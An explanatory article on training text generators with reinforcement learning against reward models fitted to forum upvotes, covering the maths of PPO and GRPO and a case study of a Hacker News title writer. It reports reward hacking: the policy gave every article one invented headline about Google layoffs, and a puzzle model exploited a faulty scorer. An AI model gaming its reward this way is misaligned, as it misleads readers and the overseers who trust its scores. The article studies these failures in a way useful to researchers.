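# Training a text generator against a reward model fitted to upvote counts

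## How a vote predictor becomes a reward

Many websites let readers upvote a post, which means clicking to show approval. The site shows the total beside the post and often uses it to rank posts on the page. Forums such as Reddit and Hacker News have kept these totals for years, so millions of pieces of writing now have a vote count attached. A language model can learn to predict that count from the text. Its predictions can then be used in place of real votes as the reward for training a second language model. The second model writes new texts, the first scores each one, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely.

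The *reward model* reads a text and returns one number as its score. The model that writes the text is called the *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the attempts that scored well. The score is a *proxy reward* for the designers' *true objective*, which in the simplest case is the number of votes that real readers would give the new text.

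The method is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to turn raw language models into assistants. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) set out the pipeline that later work has followed, which is to fit a model of human judgement and then train a policy against it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used that pipeline for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Both groups paid people for their judgements. Replacing those judgements with upvotes changes only the first step, fitting the reward model.

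### Fitting the predictor

The process starts with a collection of texts, their vote counts, and an ordinary language model. The model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a long list of numbers at each position. Its last layer, the unembedding layer, converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the list has 1,280 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

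A reward model outputs one number instead of those 50,257 scores, so engineers replace the unembedding layer with a single row of weights. This row multiplies each of the 1,280 entries by a weight and adds the results. Everything below it stays, so the model keeps what it learned about language in its earlier training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) and *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) both describe this replacement, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (print edition 2026) gives much the same design as today's default.

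The score is the number at the final position, because these models process text from left to right and only that position has taken in the whole text. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of an early OpenAI system, takes the score from the marker that ends the text and ignores the numbers at earlier positions. Training never acts on those numbers, so they mean nothing. In one of the paper's examples, the first token of a summary shows −4.87 and the end marker shows 0.65, so the score is 0.65.

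Fitting comes next. Write *x* for whatever the text belongs to (the article under a title, say), *y* for the text itself, *v* for its vote count, and *r* for the reward model's output, with φ standing for all its adjustable weights. Over N past posts, training looks for the weights that minimise the mean squared error

$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r_\phi(x_i,y_i)-\log v_i\bigr)^2 .$$

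Suppose a post received 75 votes and the model predicts 30. The natural logarithms are 4.32 and 3.40, so the gap is 0.92, and the post adds its square, 0.84, to the sum. The logarithm makes errors count by ratio, so a prediction of 12 for a post that received 30 votes adds the same amount. Other targets and losses are possible. Fitting a reward model to a number attached to each text is called *pointwise training*.

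This stage is ordinary supervised regression, not reinforcement learning. People wrote all the texts, the upvote counts were known before training began, and the model generates no text. Corbitt, in *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time to Find the Best*, built a reward model this way from 114,000 Hacker News stories, and up to that point the project only predicted upvotes. When the fit is good enough, the designers freeze the weights.

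### Why real votes cannot do the job

A new text has no votes, and posting it to collect some would be too slow for training, which needs scores by the million. Ziegler and colleagues scored 2 million texts in a typical run, and Huang and colleagues scored 1 million. A forum that accepted one machine-written draft a minute would need almost four years to get through 2 million. A frozen reward model can score a whole batch at once without human readers.

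The simplest way to use such a model requires no further training. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n candidates and the designers keep the one with the highest score. Every new text then requires n drafts, and the language model never improves. Reinforcement learning instead updates the language model's weights so that its first draft already tends to score well.

### Training the writer

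Reinforcement learning begins when the policy's own texts go to the reward model. For a policy that writes titles, one round runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of articles from a stock of them.
2. Have the policy write one or more titles for each.
3. Run the frozen reward model on every title.
4. Adjust the policy's weights so that titles with better-than-expected scores become more probable and the others less so.

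The next round then starts with the updated policy. At 512 texts a batch, 2 million texts make about 3,900 rounds. Each update to the policy changes the texts used for the next update, whereas in the first stage, the regression model's errors do not change which posts are in the archive. The update uses only the number that the reward model outputs, so real votes would work equally well if they arrived fast enough.

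Maximising the score alone would let the policy drift anywhere the score happened to be high. The standard objective therefore has a second term:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r_\phi(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr).$$

Here π with subscript θ is the policy, and the expectation is its average score over articles drawn from the stock D and the titles it writes for them. The *reference model*, π with subscript "ref", is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over texts the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the text divided by the reference model's probability for it. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence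 is penalized, and the second term is called the *KL penalty*. The formula has changed little since 2019. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) starts from the same objective, with a different letter for β.

When the reward is the natural logarithm of the predicted vote count, the penalty for departing from the reference model can be read as a percentage change in votes. Huang and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.05. If a policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write a certain title, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.30, and the penalty is 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.115. A predicted count 12 per cent higher offsets it. Whether that penalty is too small depends on how far one trusts the predictor, and they chose 0.05 for a different reward on a different scale.

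Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the writing coherent and on topic, since they had asked people to judge only style. They found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the reference model, so for some experiments they fixed the distance and let β rise or fall by at most 2 per cent per step to hold it there. Lambert reports that many developers who train models on mathematics or code now switch the penalty off, because a program can check those answers. That reason does not apply to a vote predictor, because no program can check how many votes a title would have received.

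### One step, worked through

Suppose the policy writes three titles for one article, and the reward model's outputs correspond to 12, 30 and 75 points. The rewards are the logarithms: 2.48, 3.40 and 4.32. Their mean is 3.40. Subtracting it leaves −0.92, 0 and +0.92, and these differences are the *advantages*, which measure how much better each attempt did than the policy's typical attempt. (The KL penalty is left out to keep the sums short.)

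The basic update, the policy gradient, moves the weights in the direction

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where A is the advantage and the gradient is the direction in the space of weights that makes title *y* more probable. A positive A means a step along it, a negative A a step against it. The third title becomes more likely, the first less likely, and the second exerts no push of its own. If these were the only titles the policy could write, each with probability one third, and the step moved each title's internal score by a tenth of its advantage, the probabilities would become 30.3, 33.2 and 36.4 per cent. One such step does very little. Thousands of them, each starting where the last one ended, can change a policy's style completely.

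Some articles draw votes under almost any title because of their topic, and a vote predictor can get much of its accuracy on past posts by recognising such topics. But the topic adds about the same amount to all three rewards, so subtracting the mean cancels it out. The update then depends on the predicted differences between titles for the same article, which a reward model can predict poorly even if it forecasts vote counts fairly well across a whole forum.

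### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms turn this rule into a usable procedure. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which both OpenAI groups used, addresses a practical problem: writing and scoring texts is expensive, so one wants several updates from each batch, yet after the first update the batch no longer comes from the current policy. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a text's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximises

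$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)} .$$

The clip function holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε; Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. In the worked example, training stops pushing the third title's probability up once it is 20 per cent higher than when the policy wrote the title, and stops pushing the first title's probability down once it is 20 per cent lower. In practice, the calculation runs token by token. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but many small moves can still take it far from its starting point. The KL penalty grows with that total distance.

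PPO also needs an estimate of the expected score to tell a good attempt from an average one. A *value model*, another language model, provides this by predicting at each token how much reward is still to come. Huang and colleagues started theirs from a copy of the reward model. The reward consists of a KL penalty at every token and the reward model's score, which is added only at the last token.

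The value model is usually about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive, and with one score per text it has little to learn from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching language models mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. The policy writes a group of G texts for the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expected score:

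$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Every token of a text receives that text's advantage. The rest resembles PPO, with the same clipped ratio, except that the KL penalty enters the objective directly and not by way of each text's reward:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr).$$

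In the mathematics experiments G was 64 and β was 0.04.

The worked example only subtracted the mean, which is the rule in Dr. GRPO, a later variant that Lambert describes. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, here 0.75, which turns −0.92, 0 and +0.92 into −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Three titles predicted at 29, 30 and 31 points would get almost the same advantages after division: −1.23, 0.01 and +1.22. A gap of one predicted vote, far smaller than a vote predictor's likely error, would then push the policy as hard as a gap of 45. Lambert discusses the same bias for mathematics problems, where groups with almost uniform scores may deserve the extra weight because they include the hardest questions, but it is hard to see a similar justification for titles.

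### Votes and commissioned judgements

Most reward models have never had a vote count as a target. In the usual arrangement, paid labellers look at two or more outputs that a model has written for the same prompt and choose the better one. Fitting a reward model to such choices is *pairwise training*. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, treats it as the standard recipe, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts pairwise comparison among the simplest and most common forms of feedback. The link from scores to choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers *a* to *b* as

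$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}},$$

and training adjusts the reward model until the choices people made come out as probable as possible. Ziegler and colleagues used a four-way version, in which a labeller picked the best of four continuations. They had tried asking for absolute scores, and found that people struggled to give consistent ones.

A model of log votes fits into the same formula. If *r* is the logarithm of a predicted count, the right-hand side reduces to one count divided by the sum of the two, so a title predicted at 75 points should beat one predicted at 30 in 71 per cent of comparisons. But no forum reader made that comparison, because the two titles would have headed different posts, perhaps on different days. Commissioned comparisons hold the prompt fixed, so they directly measure the difference between outputs for the same prompt, which is what the policy's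 update depends on. A vote archive seldom contains the same article under two titles, so the reward model has to infer that difference from posts that also differ in other ways.

Votes are plentiful, and a forum's archive of them costs next to nothing, while hiring people to judge outputs is expensive. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to rank outputs for 33,000 prompts. Ziegler and colleagues bought 60,000 labels for each summarisation model from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Lambert recounts that the expense has led many developers to use language models as judges instead of people.

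Paid labels are also fairly noisy. On four-way choices, where guessing gives 25 per cent agreement, Ziegler's team agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, but with the hired labellers only 38 per cent of the time on sentiment and 46 per cent on summaries. The reward models that Huang and colleagues fitted to about 93,000 comparisons predicted 63 to 69 per cent of held-out choices correctly, depending on model size, where guessing would get 50 per cent. A count of 200 votes pools 200 people's decisions. It also records how well a text did, which a choice between two outputs does not.

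*Distribution shift*, the gap between the texts a reward model was fitted on and those it has to score, is a harder problem with votes than with labels. In the standard pipeline, labellers judge text that a model wrote, and the gap arises as the policy changes during training. With votes, the gap exists before the first update, because voters judged text that people wrote and the reward model must score a machine's drafts. Ziegler and colleagues countered the shift in the standard pipeline by collecting new labels on the current policy's output and refitting the reward model 19 times during a run. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71 per cent of the time to one trained against a reward model that was never refitted. Refitting made no difference for the simpler style tasks. The equivalent remedy for votes would be to post the policy's drafts on a live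 forum and wait for people to vote on them.

An upvote count records only the approval of the forum's voters. Ouyang and colleagues noted that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values in general. A forum's voters are also a specific group, but nobody selected them. They chose the site and which posts to open, and they voted for their own reasons, which may include agreement, amusement or loyalty as well as quality.

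Even when paid labellers are given instructions, the result can surprise the people who wrote them. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction about copying. The policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which is an easy way to be accurate, and the labellers preferred these extracts even to summaries written by people. A team that dislikes such a result can rewrite the instructions and buy new labels, but this isn't possible with an archive of votes, which were cast without the team's instructions.

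## A case report: writing titles for Hacker News

Kyle Corbitt is the founder of OpenPipe, a company that helps businesses train their own language models. He tried both stages of the method on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where users submit a link or a short text under a title. He wanted a model that could read an article and write a title that would earn many votes. He described the project informally in a blog post, replies to readers, a conference talk and a podcast interview. Together, these accounts cover the work from the archive of votes to the trained model, including the point where the training went wrong.

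### The predictor

The blog post, from October 2024, covers only the first stage. To keep things simple, Corbitt used only stories whose text was on Hacker News itself. He trained the model on about 114,000 of them to predict the logarithm of the vote count from the title, author, date and body. Training took about an hour and a half on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, and cost $4.05.

The root-mean-square error was 1.11. Because the target was a logarithm, this means predictions were typically off by a factor of e^1.11, or about three. A story predicted at 30 points might well end up with 10 or 90. Whether that is good depends on how it compares with the error from predicting the same average for every story, which is larger when vote counts vary more widely. In a later interview, Corbitt called the correlation between predicted and actual scores very strong, though he gave no figure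 and added that upvotes contain a lot of randomness.

When Corbitt ran the model over the whole collection, it predicted too many votes for stories that did badly and too few for stories that did well. Any regression on a noisy target tends to do this, so the pattern is not evidence of a fault in this model.

The data also contained an unexplained bump around 2016. When a reader asked about it, Corbitt replied that he had not found the cause and planned to ask the site's moderator. One commenter guessed that low-scoring stories from before about 2015 were missing from the data. Another suggested that the cause was an old rule that made submitters choose between a link and text, but a third pointed out that changing that rule should hardly affect a sample made up only of text stories. If the first guess is right, successful stories are overrepresented in the older part of the archive, and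 a model fitted to it without dates would overestimate how many votes that kind of writing usually gets.

### What readers objected to

Corbitt submitted the blog post to Hacker News, where it received 217 points and 95 comments. The words "reinforcement learning" in the title puzzled several readers. The commenter jampekka said, correctly, that the title was misleading because the $4.80 it mentioned had paid for ordinary supervised learning. Another reader replied, also correctly, that the post was the first part of a series and left the reinforcement learning for later.

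A commenter called Nevermark advised leaving the author and date out of the model's inputs, fearing that the model would otherwise make little use of the title and body "because it will use the easiest discriminator it can". A title writer can't change the author or the date, and a model fitted to past dates has no examples from the future. Simple arithmetic is enough to find which authors get the most votes.

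It may still be better to include the author and date when fitting the reward model, and to hold them constant while the policy writes. If famous authors tend to write short, flat titles and get many votes because readers know their names, a model fitted without author names will attribute those votes to the style of the titles. A policy trained against it will then learn a habit that does nothing for an unknown writer. Including the author lets the model attribute the votes to the name instead. Nevermark's point does weaken the error figure of 1.11, because some of the model's accuracy may come from cues that no title can alter. Corbitt may have eventually accepted the advice, since his later description of the reward model mentions only the title and the body.

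Commenters also discussed timing and luck. One, hnburnsy, had submitted items that drew little attention, then seen them become popular when someone else posted them later. On this account, a good post fails if too few people see it in its first hours. Dubach, who built a separate predictor for Hacker News titles in *Social Media Success Prediction*, also names timing, the news cycle and the submitter as influences that are not visible in a title.

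One reader asked what score the model gave Corbitt's own post. Corbitt answered that the post was "a little bit out of distribution" because it linked to an outside website, and he had trained the model only on text hosted on Hacker News. He was thinking of collecting linked articles and repeating the analysis.

### A thousand good steps, then one title

Corbitt describes the title writer in his talk *How to Train Your Agent* (2025), which is mostly about an assistant that searches email. He told the story again in May 2026 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*.

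The reward model in this second stage may not have been the one from the blog post. In the interview, Corbitt said he had used a web crawler to gather the bodies of about 100,000 stories, which suggests that he had since included linked articles. In late 2024 OpenPipe was also sharing a dataset of 5.48 million scraped Hacker News stories and a small language model labelled as a Hacker News story classifier. Corbitt did not say which model supplied the reward, so the error of 1.11 may not apply.

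The training algorithm was probably GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same prompt. OpenPipe built a training library around GRPO, *ART: Agent Reinforcement Trainer*, and Corbitt's launch post, *ART Trainer*, lists title generation among the library's early successes. According to Hilton, Corbitt and colleagues (2025), the user's code collects several attempts from the current model and gives each a reward. The attempts then go in groups to a server, which updates a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) and loads it for the next round. OpenPipe also recommends the two-stage method to users who have feedback from a live product.

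Corbitt set aside a collection of stories with their titles removed and had the policy write a catchy title for each. He read many of the titles from roughly the first 1,000 steps and, "as someone who spends way too much time on Hacker News", thought they looked good. The policy had learned, for example, that the site's preferred style is to capitalise only the first letter.

The reward jumped around step 1,200. Corbitt looked at the output and found that the policy had stopped using the articles and was giving every one the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce".

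The two accounts describe the same failure but differ in their details. In the interview, Corbitt said the jump came after perhaps 100 steps, though he did not remember the number well, and that the title announced Google was laying off 75 per cent of its workforce with immediate effect. He also said there that the average predicted score went from about 3 points to about 180. The talk is probably more reliable on the number of steps, because he was showing the audience the reward curve at the time.

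### Why one title could win for every article

This happened because every title in the archive appeared with the story it was submitted for. The fitting data therefore contained few or no mismatched titles, and no votes showing how such posts fare, so the regression did not teach the model to check whether a title matched its story.

The archive also left open which part of a post the votes belonged to. When a story about layoffs at Google did well, both the title and the body mentioned the layoffs, and a model could predict the votes equally well from either. Suppose the fitted model came close to a simple sum,

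$$r(x,y)\approx f(x)+g(y),$$

where f depends only on the article *x* and g only on the title *y*. Such a model could predict the archive quite well. But when the policy looks for the best title, f(x) is the same for all the candidates and drops out. The best title is the one with the highest g(y), and it is the same title for every article. For the best title to depend on the article, the reward needs a third term that falls when the two don't match, and the archive gave the model little reason to learn one.

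Normally the article determines the topic of its title. But if the reward model inferred the topic mainly from the title, the policy could replace a dull topic with sensational news about Google. Such news earned votes in the archive because something had happened. A title that reports an invented event gets the same prediction, since the reward model has no access to the facts.

The gains in the good phase may have come from the same part of the reward. Sentence-style capitalisation raises the predicted score of almost any title, whatever the article, and reporting mass layoffs at Google raises it much more.

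Corbitt said in the talk that the title probably would get upvoted on Hacker News. That seems plausible for the first such post, at least until readers opened the article, but not for the hundredth in a row. Real votes depend on what else is on the site, whereas the reward model scores each title without taking previous ones into account, so it doesn't penalize repetition.

### Why the change came so suddenly

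Early in training, a policy would almost never give the Google title to an article about, say, databases. Training can't reinforce the title until it appears among the attempts, but GRPO then favours it strongly. If seven of the eight titles in an article's group are predicted to get 3 points and one is predicted to get 180, GRPO gives the exceptional title an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The Google title scores highest in any group that contains it, so it can be reinforced on every article, whereas a title that suits only one article is reinforced only on that article. Each update makes the Google title more likely to appear in the next batch and be reinforced again, so its frequency can climb very quickly.

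The process is also hard to reverse. When all eight attempts at an article produce the same title, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. If one attempt differs, it gets the lowest score in its group, and the update makes that title less likely.

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent a policy from moving this far. Corbitt does not say whether he used one or how large it was. If the reward was the logarithm of predicted votes, going from 3 points to 180 raised it by log 60, or 4.09. With β at 0.05, the value that Huang and colleagues chose for a different task, the penalty in the standard objective would cancel this gain only at a divergence of about 82. The title has about eight tokens, so a divergence of 82 would require the reference model to give each of them an average probability of around one in 28,000. That is unlikely, because the words after "Google lays off" are easy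 to predict. GRPO rescales the rewards, which changes the exact balance, but a penalty of ordinary size would probably not have prevented the shift.

### What the reward curve could not show

Corbitt was watching a curve of the average score from the reward model. The identical title maximised that score, so the curve could only go up. A rise means that the policy has found something the reward model scores highly, so a better way of writing titles would also have raised the curve.

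Even the suddenness of the jump was only weak evidence of trouble. Corbitt showed two other reward curves in the same talk. The email assistant's curve also rose sharply near the beginning, apparently because the model had learned to use its search tools, and that assistant later answered 96 per cent of questions correctly. The other curve came from a colleague training a model on Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. It rose sharply around step 40, and the colleague announced that the model had solved the game. But the model was putting every word into every group, and the scoring program gave this full marks because it did not check that each group had only four words.

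Somebody had to read the outputs to tell these cases apart, as Corbitt advises. Counting the distinct titles would also have worked here, since the count would have fallen to one.

Corbitt is fairly relaxed about reward hacking in small projects. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a model that finds a trick will use it as often as possible, so a random sample of outputs after 50 or 100 steps will probably reveal it. His team usually does three to eight short runs with a customer before starting a long one, reading the outputs and correcting the scoring between runs. He conceded that this is harder when a single run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

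His argument is weaker for tricks that look like good work than for those that look absurd once someone reads them. If the policy had learned to overstate each article's findings slightly, an experienced Hacker News reader might have seen the titles as improvements, and the reward would have risen gradually, with no jump to prompt a closer look. Corbitt's accounts don't rule this out for the first 1,000 steps, because he describes judging how good the titles looked but doesn't mention checking them against the articles.

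### The fix

Corbitt added a second language model as a judge to check whether the article supported everything in the title. In the version he told on the podcast, an unsupported title scored zero regardless of the reward model's prediction. He said training then went smoothly.

This made part of the reward depend on whether the title matches the article, which the vote predictor had not done. The Google title now fails unless the article reports those layoffs. But the requirement came from Corbitt, not from the votes. If he had wanted only votes, a false title that fooled readers would have counted as a success.

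The check is also narrow. A title can pass if it picks out the most alarming true detail in a long, balanced article, or leaves out a qualification that changes the meaning. The vote predictor still rewards such titles if they resemble ones that did well. The judge is also an imperfect model, so training will favour any unsupported claims it tends to miss.

### Evidence from a single run

Corbitt's run shows that this failure can happen. His vote predictor seemed useful on real posts, but it gave its highest scores to a title unrelated to the article, and ordinary training found that title. The explanation about mismatched pairs fits what he saw, but he did not test it. One test would be to pair real titles with articles from other posts and check whether the reward model's predictions fall.

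One run cannot show how often such failures occur, or whether a different reward model, a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop would have prevented this one.

It is also unknown whether the titles were any good. Corbitt judged those from the first 1,000 steps by reading them himself, and for the period after the fix he reports only that the training worked. A direct test would compare the votes Hacker News readers give the same articles under their original and generated titles. He mentions no such test in the talk or the interview, and none appears to have been published.

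## Prediction studies: how well vote counts can be fitted

Corbitt's predictor was typically off by a factor of about three on posts from one forum. Other researchers have fitted models to votes on Hacker News, Reddit and Bluesky, with different choices of what number to predict and how to score errors. These choices mainly affect accuracy in ordinary forecasting, but when the forecast serves as a reward, they also affect what kind of text the policy learns to write.

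### What number to predict

Suppose text A always gets 20 votes, while text B gets 400 votes one time in ten and a single vote otherwise. A regression fitted by squared error predicts the average of its target, so each text's score depends on the target the designers chose.

| Target | Text A | Text B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 20 | 40.9 | B |
| Natural logarithm of the count | 3.00 | 0.60 | A |
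| 1 for at least 100 votes, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.10 | B |
| 1 for at least 10 votes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.10 | A |
| 1 for beating the other text, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | A |

Because 400 is 20 times 20, going from 20 votes to 400 adds as much to the logarithm as going from 1 to 20. Text B's logarithm is therefore 3.00 above text A's one time in ten and 3.00 below it the other nine times. A policy rewarded with predicted raw counts would learn to write risky texts like B, while one rewarded with predicted logarithms would learn to write dependable texts like A. Either reward can be suitable, depending on the purpose. A company launching a product may need one big hit, while the editor of a weekly newsletter would probably prefer 20 votes every time.

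Raw counts are also hard to fit. An error of 1,000 votes on one viral story adds as much squared error as an error of 10 votes on each of 10,000 ordinary stories, so a handful of stories can dominate the result. Most researchers avoid raw counts for this reason.

Zero has no logarithm, so Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, add one to every count first. Adding one isn't enough for Reddit comments, whose score is upvotes minus downvotes and can fall well below zero. Zayats and Ostendorf (2017), in *Conversation Modeling on Reddit using a Graph-Structured LSTM*, sorted comments into eight levels instead. The bottom level contains comments scoring below 1, and each of the next six takes the lower half of the remaining comments. The top level contains the rest, roughly one in 64 of the comments scoring 1 or more.

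Such levels measure rank, which can also correct for audience size, since fifty votes may be routine in a large community but exceptional in a small one. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) labels a Reddit comment "high" if its score is in the top 5 per cent for its community and "low" if it is below the 70th percentile, and leaves out the rest. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, uses a comment's percentile within its thread.

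Ranks remove most of the extra reward for a very high vote count, because a comment at the 99th percentile can hardly rise further. A yes-or-no label removes all of the extra reward above its threshold. Dubach counted a Hacker News story as a hit if it reached 100 points, so a story with 101 points counts the same as one with 2,000, while one with 99 counts as a failure.

*WildReward* (2026) fits a reward model to four grades of user feedback from chatbot conversations. It uses ordinal regression, which accounts for the order of the grades without assuming that they are equally spaced. But a policy is trained on a single number as its reward, so designers still have to convert the grades into a score and decide how much reward a highly graded response gets.

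### Averages, medians and shrinkage

A regression on logarithms predicts the average logarithm, and exponentiating that doesn't give the average number of votes. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, it gives the median, which half of similar posts exceed. The average is higher by a factor of

$$e^{\sigma^2/2},$$

where σ is the spread of the errors. Corbitt's figure of 1.11 gives 1.85, so a story that his model put at 30 points would have a median of 30 and an average of about 56.

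If this factor is the same for every title, it doesn't affect the policy, because subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. It matters when some titles' scores vary more than others'. For example, two titles with a median of 30 points and spreads of 0.5 and 1.5 have the same logarithmic reward, but their averages are 34 and 92 points.

Statisticians often use a count model instead, such as negative binomial regression, which allows for counts that vary much more than chance alone would produce. It fits the logarithm of the average count, which differs from the average of the logarithm. Text B would score log 40.9, or 3.71, and text A 3.00. So a reward model of this kind favours texts with a small chance of a very high count, just as one fitted to raw counts does, even though its output is on a log scale.

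*How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) applies negative binomial regression to upvotes on Moltbook, a site where AI agents write the posts and cast the votes. Posts on philosophical questions received about 1.58 times as many upvotes as others, after controlling for the other variables. Each additional comment was associated with about 1.7 per cent more upvotes, but a reward model could not use comment counts to score a draft, because a draft has no comments yet.

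A short calculation shows how far a sound regression will under-predict hits, as Corbitt's did. Let *t* be a story's log votes and *p* the prediction, both measured from the average. If the prediction is the true average for stories with those features, its error is uncorrelated with it, so the covariance of *p* and *t* equals the variance of *p*. The slope of a line that gives the typical prediction for each outcome is then

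$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}=R^2,$$

the share of the variance in outcomes that the predictions explain. At an R² of 0.3, stories that finished 2 log units above average, with 7.4 times the typical number of votes, have an average prediction only 0.6 above, or 1.8 times the typical number.

Many of the stories that did very well were partly lucky, and that luck can't be predicted from the text. When stories are grouped by prediction rather than by result, the predictions are right on average. For example, stories predicted to finish 0.6 above the mean do so on average.

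Stretching the predictions until they match the hits would make them worse forecasts and weaken the KL penalty. In the standard objective, dividing the reward by 0.3 while leaving β unchanged has the same effect as keeping the reward and multiplying β by 0.3.

### Which text is better for the same prompt

Log votes can be thought of as a sum of three parts:

$$\log v=b(x)+w(x,y)+\varepsilon .$$

Here *b* is the effect of the circumstances (the story, who posted it, and when), *w* is the effect of the wording, and ε is luck. Since *b* cancels out of the policy's update, only *w* should matter to that update.

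Suppose, for illustration, that log votes have a variance of 2.0, with 0.6 from circumstances, 0.1 from wording and 1.3 from luck. A model that captures the circumstances perfectly but ignores wording has an R² of 0.30, and it can't distinguish a good title from a bad one for the same story. A model that captures only the wording has an R² of 0.05, but it always ranks the title with the better prospects higher. A developer who chose between them by overall fit would pick the first model, which is useless for choosing titles.

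The reward model may be worse than useless. If its score depends on the topic given in the title, the policy can exploit that, as Corbitt's policy did with titles about layoffs at Google.

Pairwise training on texts for the same prompt avoids learning *b* at all. The usual loss follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, write it as

$$L=-\log\sigma\bigl(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

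The loss is 0.69 when the two texts have equal scores, 0.13 when the text with more votes scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so recognising a popular topic that both texts share doesn't reduce it. The disadvantage is that a win by one vote counts as much as a win by a thousand.

Fitting the difference in log votes between two texts for the same prompt keeps the margins. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this with ordinary regression in theory and in experiments. It assumes that the true reward has the form above, with a *b* that may be too irregular for the model to represent. The error bound for ordinary regression contains a term for this misfit, which more data doesn't remove, while the bound for regression on differences has no such term. The paper also constructs a case in which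 ordinary regression keeps choosing worse responses, while regression on differences almost certainly chooses the best ones once there are enough prompts.

Using differences in reward can work less well when the archive's responses to each prompt are nearly all alike, because comparing them reveals little and subtraction discards information in the absolute rewards. In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses to each, ordinary regression chose better responses than the difference-based method when *b* was zero. When unusual responses made up only 2 per cent of the data, it kept that advantage for small values of *b* but lost it as *b* grew.

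Lee and colleagues then tested real text by having a small Llama model write 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and treating the scores of three existing reward models as the truth. They trained simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and measured how far the responses the scorers chose for the other 200 fell short of the best available ones. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, fitting differences gave a smaller shortfall for all three reward models. With 512 responses, the shortfall was 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 per cent smaller.

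No archive of votes is that dense. But the hour, topic and audience size probably shift vote counts much more than prompts shift a reward model's scores, which is a reason to predict differences rather than absolute values. Meta has reported a related weakness in advertising, where a pointwise model was worse at ranking similar ads.

A team with a grouped archive doesn't need to form the pairs because, as Lee and colleagues note, subtracting each prompt's average error from its individual errors gives the same loss in much less time. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* does something equivalent by giving each thread its own constant in the regression. For titles, the nearest thing to a grouped archive is a set of posts that resubmit the same content under new titles. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 study of such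 posts on Reddit by Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec, which found that the wording of the title had a significant effect on popularity.

### How much the text explains

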